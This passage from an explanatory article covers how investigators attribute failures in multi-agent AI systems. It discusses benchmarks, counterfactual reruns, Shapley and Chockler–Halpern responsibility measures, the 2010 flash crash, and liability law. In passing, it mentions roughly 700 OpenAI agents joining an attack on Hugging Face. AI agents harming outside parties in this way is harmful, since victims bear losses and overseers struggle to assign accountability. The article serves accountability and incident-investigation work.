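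Scores can be much higher when researchers plant the error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the dataset's single-agent runs because attribution on them was "nearly saturated". But planting an error guarantees that each failure has a single, known cause, which investigators of real incidents can't assume.

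Tracing a failure also depends on what the log records. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with records of everything each agent received and produced. An AI investigator with the complete records named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Chen and colleagues also concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its logs contain only outputs. The accountants' log had the same gap, since it recorded both orders but not the request that arrived between them.

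A reporting scheme could still use attributions that are often wrong about individual failures. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, all three methods using GPT-4o correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. Similarly, an analyst with a thousand reports might learn that browsing agents need attention without being able to say what went wrong in any particular report.

### Experts disagree too

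A benchmark needs a right answer, and for many failures experts do not agree on one. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by only one. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. One expert might expect them to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing a program.

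According to In and colleagues, earlier tests made AI models look worse than they are because the tests accepted only one answer. When the researchers ran each model several times and compared its collected answers with those of all three experts, the models did far better than chance. This supports using a model to list possible causes. It gives less support to a report that names one culprit, since the experts often could not agree on one.

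Some of the disagreement is about which rule to use for assigning responsibility. Zhang and colleagues pick the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues pick the point where recovery became impossible, so an agent whose job is to catch mistakes is responsible if it misses one. If the payment agent's job included looking for duplicate invoices, this rule would assign the failure to the payment agent, while the earliest-error rule would assign it to an error made before the invoices existed.

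Other failures contain no decisive action. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examines 596 failures by customer service agents. Only 66 of them, or 11%, included an action after which success was impossible. Usually the agent gave up, often by handing the customer to a person. By convention, the label for such a failure goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. A rule that always named the last step was therefore right 67 to 96% of the time, but it did little better than chance on failures with a decisive action that a rerun could confirm. A company that advertises 80% accuracy for its attribution software should have to report this rule's accuracy on the same cases.

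### Replaying an incident with one action changed

An investigator can form a theory about the cause by reading the log, then test it with a rerun. The investigator restores the agents and everything they were using to their state just before the suspect action, changes that action and lets the agents continue. The test requires many such reruns, as well as others that keep the original action for comparison.

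*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used this method to test how well AI models investigate failures. A model reads a failed run and may replace one action. The original agent then continues from that point five times with the new action and five times with the old one, and the model's score is the difference between the two success rates. The reruns with the old action are needed because some agents would have recovered on a second try anyway. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points across 62 failures.

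Canale and Soulis point out that an action can rescue a run without correcting the original cause. Blocking the payment for the extra laptops might save the accountants $9,000, but they still wouldn't know why their agent ordered twice.

Suppose an investigator reruns the laptop purchase 20 times with the sales agent's request to send the order again, and 20 times with an ordinary acknowledgement in its place. The accountants end up with a duplicate in 18 of the runs with the request and in 12 of the runs without it. The estimated effect of the request is:

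18/20 − 12/20 = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30

A rough 95% interval is:

0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 20) = 0.30 ± 0.25

The request could therefore have raised the risk by anywhere from 5 to 55 percentage points. With so few runs, the approximation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a probability of about 6% for a difference at least this extreme if the request had no effect. With 80 runs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 17 and 43 percentage points.

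Even an exact figure would only describe a tendency, and the accountants want to know what caused one particular incident. If the request never prevents a duplicate, 12 of every 18 duplicates that follow it would have happened anyway, so there is only a one in three chance that the request caused the duplicate in the original incident. Both companies still have something to fix, because the buying agent duplicates orders far too often even without the request.

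A rerun can also mislead, however large the sample, because changing one action alters what the agent sees next, and the two runs soon have little in common. In tests described in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs.

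*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that redoing an early step also redoes every random choice after it. A harmless early step can then appear to matter, because redoing it gives the agent another chance to avoid the real mistake later. Shah suggests looking for the last step where a fresh choice still makes a clear difference to the result.

It is difficult to restore a run exactly to an earlier point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 moments from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. To test the restoration alone, they used a fixed program in place of an AI model. In one experiment, five copies restored from the same saved moment always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20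 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved record omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run.

An investigator who only checked the copies against each other would have missed the problem. It did not change the final result of any task in this experiment, so its practical importance is unclear. However, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that if a flawed restoration does shift the results in one direction, averaging over more reruns generally cannot remove the shift.

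When several companies are involved, the investigator needs their agents as well as their logs. The supplier may have updated its sales agent since the incident, and the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack could not rerun OpenAI's withdrawn model. Sometimes the investigator only needs to vary one agent's messages. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called C3 that holds the earlier conversation fixed, tries different messages from a single agent and compares what follows. But the other agents still have to respond to each new message, so somebody must run or imitate them.

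### Two ways to divide the laptops

Changing one action at a time gives misleading results when more than one action contributes to a failure. If a failure needs two mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each mistake seems responsible for the whole failure. But if either mistake is enough to cause the failure, both seem harmless, because correcting just one doesn't prevent it.

The laptop case can have both features. Suppose the accountants lose money if their buying agent sends the duplicate order and either the sales agent ships it or the payment agent pays for it. Returning unpaid laptops costs money, and so does recovering a payment for laptops that never came. In the incident, all three agents acted. Stopping the duplicate order would have prevented the loss, but stopping only the shipment or only the payment would not have. A test that removes one agent's action at a time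 would therefore attribute the whole loss to the buying agent.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, accounts for combinations of actions. The investigator imagines adding the three agents' actions one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which action brings about the loss in each order.

| Sequence | Agent whose action completes the loss |
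|---|---|
| Buying, sales, payment | Sales |
| Buying, payment, sales | Payment |
| Sales, buying, payment | Buying |
| Sales, payment, buying | Buying |
| Payment, buying, sales | Buying |
| Payment, sales, buying | Buying |

The buying agent completes the loss in four of the six sequences, so its share is 2/3. The sales and payment agents each complete it in one, so their shares are 1/6 each.

Shah applied the same idea to agents' steps, using reruns to estimate how often each combination leads to failure. In one artificial example, a failure occurred only if two steps both went wrong, so the two were equally responsible by design. The method came close to this, giving them shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant third step almost nothing. Shah has so far checked the method only on artificial examples like this one.

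Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something else. They ask how many other things would have had to change before the outcome depended on a given action. If the smallest such number is k, the action's degree of responsibility is:

1 / (k + 1)

Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five supporters would have to switch sides before any one of the rest could change the result alone, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

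The loss on the laptops already depends on the duplicate order, so the buying agent's degree is 1. The loss would depend on the shipment only if the payment agent had not paid. That is one change, so the sales agent's degree is 1/2. The payment agent's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning.

These three degrees of responsibility add up to 2 because each measures how close an agent's action came to being decisive, and one agent's figure need not fall when another's rises. The Shapley value instead divides a total, which is useful to people who have to split a bill. The six log entries give no basis for choosing between the two measures.

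The log also does not establish the rule that both calculations started from. Perhaps the supplier collects unwanted goods free of charge and refunds any order it has not shipped. The accountants would then lose money only if all three agents acted. Or perhaps the loss was complete as soon as the laptops left the warehouse, and the payment a second later added nothing to it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it. The second child's degree of responsibility is 0, even though the second child's stone would otherwise have broken the bottle.

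| How the loss comes about | Shapley shares (buying, sales, payment) | Degrees of responsibility (buying, sales, payment) |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order, plus shipment or payment | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| The same, but the shipment completes the loss before the payment | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 0 |
| Duplicate order, shipment and payment all necessary | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The six log entries would be identical in every row, so an investigator has to get the rule from the contracts, the returns policy and the people who know how the business works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a complete record does not establish why a run failed, because one record may support several explanations.

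Neither measure accounts for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected an action to have. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and nine have blanks, but nobody knows who has the live ones. Only one marksman caused the death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The payment company saw two invoices that matched two orders, so it could argue that its blame was close to zero. The accountants could reply that a company whose business is paying invoices should have known that duplicates are common. Chockler and Halpern accept that in law, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

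### What trading records could and couldn't settle

In the "flash crash" on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. Much of the trading came from automated programs that belonged to different firms and reacted to one another. These programs followed much simpler rules than today's AI agents, but the crash is a good test of how much investigators can learn from excellent records.

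The investigators worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the SEC analysed trades in over 19 billion shares, as well as the best prices at each exchange for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the trading day. ThinkAdvisor (2010) reported that staff also interviewed traders. The investigators published preliminary findings after 12 days, but the full report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), took nearly five months.

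The regulators established in great detail who did what. One firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sent orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other programs traded the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the firm's program sold faster.

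People who read the report still disagreed about the cause of the crash. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* described it as tracing the crash to a single trade. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". He noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day and that buyers were already scarce when the large sale began. The exchange where the contracts traded objected that the sale made up less than 9% of trading in those contracts while the sale was under way.

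In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and claimed that he had contributed to the crash. The 2010 report had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists still argue about how much difference he made.

The dispute has lasted because nobody can rerun the market without the large sale, or without Sarao. The closest comparison is a day in the previous 12 months when the same firm sold at least as many contracts over more than five hours without causing a crash. This suggests that the speed of the sale mattered, but the market was also under more strain in May, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed.

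The records also had gaps. ForexLive (2010) reported that for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's prices for 1,665 securities reached the public 5 to 20 seconds late, or more. A program's purchase at a strange price may have been a reasonable response to old information. To judge it fairly, an investigator would need to know what information the program had received by then, much as the investigator of the laptops needed to see the request for a repeat.

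In 2012 the SEC ordered the national securities exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, to create the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers must report to this single database, which tracks every order for shares and listed options from the moment a customer places it. Identifiers link an order's records as it passes between firms, and brokers must keep the clocks on their automated systems within 50 milliseconds of official time. Brokers began reporting in 2020, ten years after the crash.

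The audit trail makes it much quicker to establish who traded, when and through whom. But it doesn't cover futures, so the 75,000 contracts would not be in it. It also can't show what would have happened if somebody had traded differently. A similar database for AI agents would settle many arguments about which agent acted, but would leave many about causes unresolved.

### Who pays when nobody can name the faulty agent?

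In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, when the people involved were mostly programmers and managers inside one company. When a failure involves multiple AI agents, the people who contributed to it may work for different companies that don't know about each other.

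Srinivasan explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog why existing American law fits such cases badly. Product liability law can hold the company that assembles a product responsible for its parts, but it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose the other agents while it works. An employer is liable for what an employee does on its behalf, but when one company's agent passes work to another's, it may be unclear who authorised what. Courts can also divide damages among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each one contributed, and most multi-agent systems do not record enough of what passes between agents to provide it.

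AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. On a plain reading, this would bar all three companies in the laptop case from that defence. It does not specify how a court should divide the loss among them.

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. She also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability, and offers three possibilities:

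- **Proportional fault:** each company pays for its own share of the harm.
- **Joint and several liability:** the victim can collect the full amount from any of the liable companies, which then settle up among themselves.
- **A presumption against the orchestrator:** the developer of the agent that coordinated the others is primarily responsible unless it can prove otherwise.

Suppose the accountants lost $9,000. If a court used the Shapley shares, the accountants would bear $6,000 because of their own agent's part, and the supplier and the payment company would owe $1,500 each. If it scaled the degrees of responsibility to add up to 1, the other two would owe $2,250 each. Dividing the loss in proportion to fault therefore requires the answer that the log could not provide, although courts have long divided fault by judgement, without a formula.

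The rules differ most when a liable party can't pay. If the court used the Shapley shares and the supplier went bankrupt, the accountants would get only $1,500 under proportional fault. Under joint and several liability, they could collect $3,000 from the payment company, which would have to try to recover half from the supplier. The presumption against the orchestrator would not help the accountants, because none of the three agents coordinated the others.

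Proving the cause may be an even bigger obstacle. A claimant in an American civil case normally has to show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. In the imaginary reruns, the supplier's request raised the risk of a duplicate from 60% to 90%, but there was only a one in three chance that it caused the duplicate that occurred. The supplier could therefore win every such case, even though its agent caused a third of the duplicates that followed its requests.

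Strict liability would avoid much of this. A company would be liable for harm its agents did to outsiders, even if it had not been careless. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability for makers of some software for similar reasons. Strict liability is particularly useful when one company runs all the agents. OpenAI operated all of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, so under such a rule Hugging Face would not need to find out which of them did the damage. If several companies ran the agents, the victim would still have to show that each company's agent took part, but it could often do so using logs and agent identities.

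The main objection to strict liability is that it can fall on a company that could not have prevented the accident. The payment company might respond by charging more or by refusing to deal with other firms' agents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the laptop case that might be the supplier, which could have checked whether the second order repeated the first, or the accountants, who could have limited their agent to one order per approval. Working out which precaution was cheaper takes some effort, but it doesn't require reruns or a theory of why the buying agent behaved as it did.

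The European Union has moved some way in this direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly liable. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively hard to prove, a court can presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. Only individuals can claim, so the directive could help a person whose data an agent destroyed but not the accountants' firm.

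Courts have also shifted the burden of proof in cases that don't involve computers. In *Summers v. Tice* (Supreme Court of California, 1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man at the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The court held that both hunters were liable unless one could show that he had not fired it.

That rule applies to people who have all been careless, and a company whose agent followed reasonable instructions may not have been careless. But a legislature could extend the rule to any company that failed to keep a record of what its agent sent and received. Under such a law, if the supplier had deleted the request for a repeat, a court would presume that the supplier's agent had caused the second order, and the supplier would have to prove otherwise without the log.
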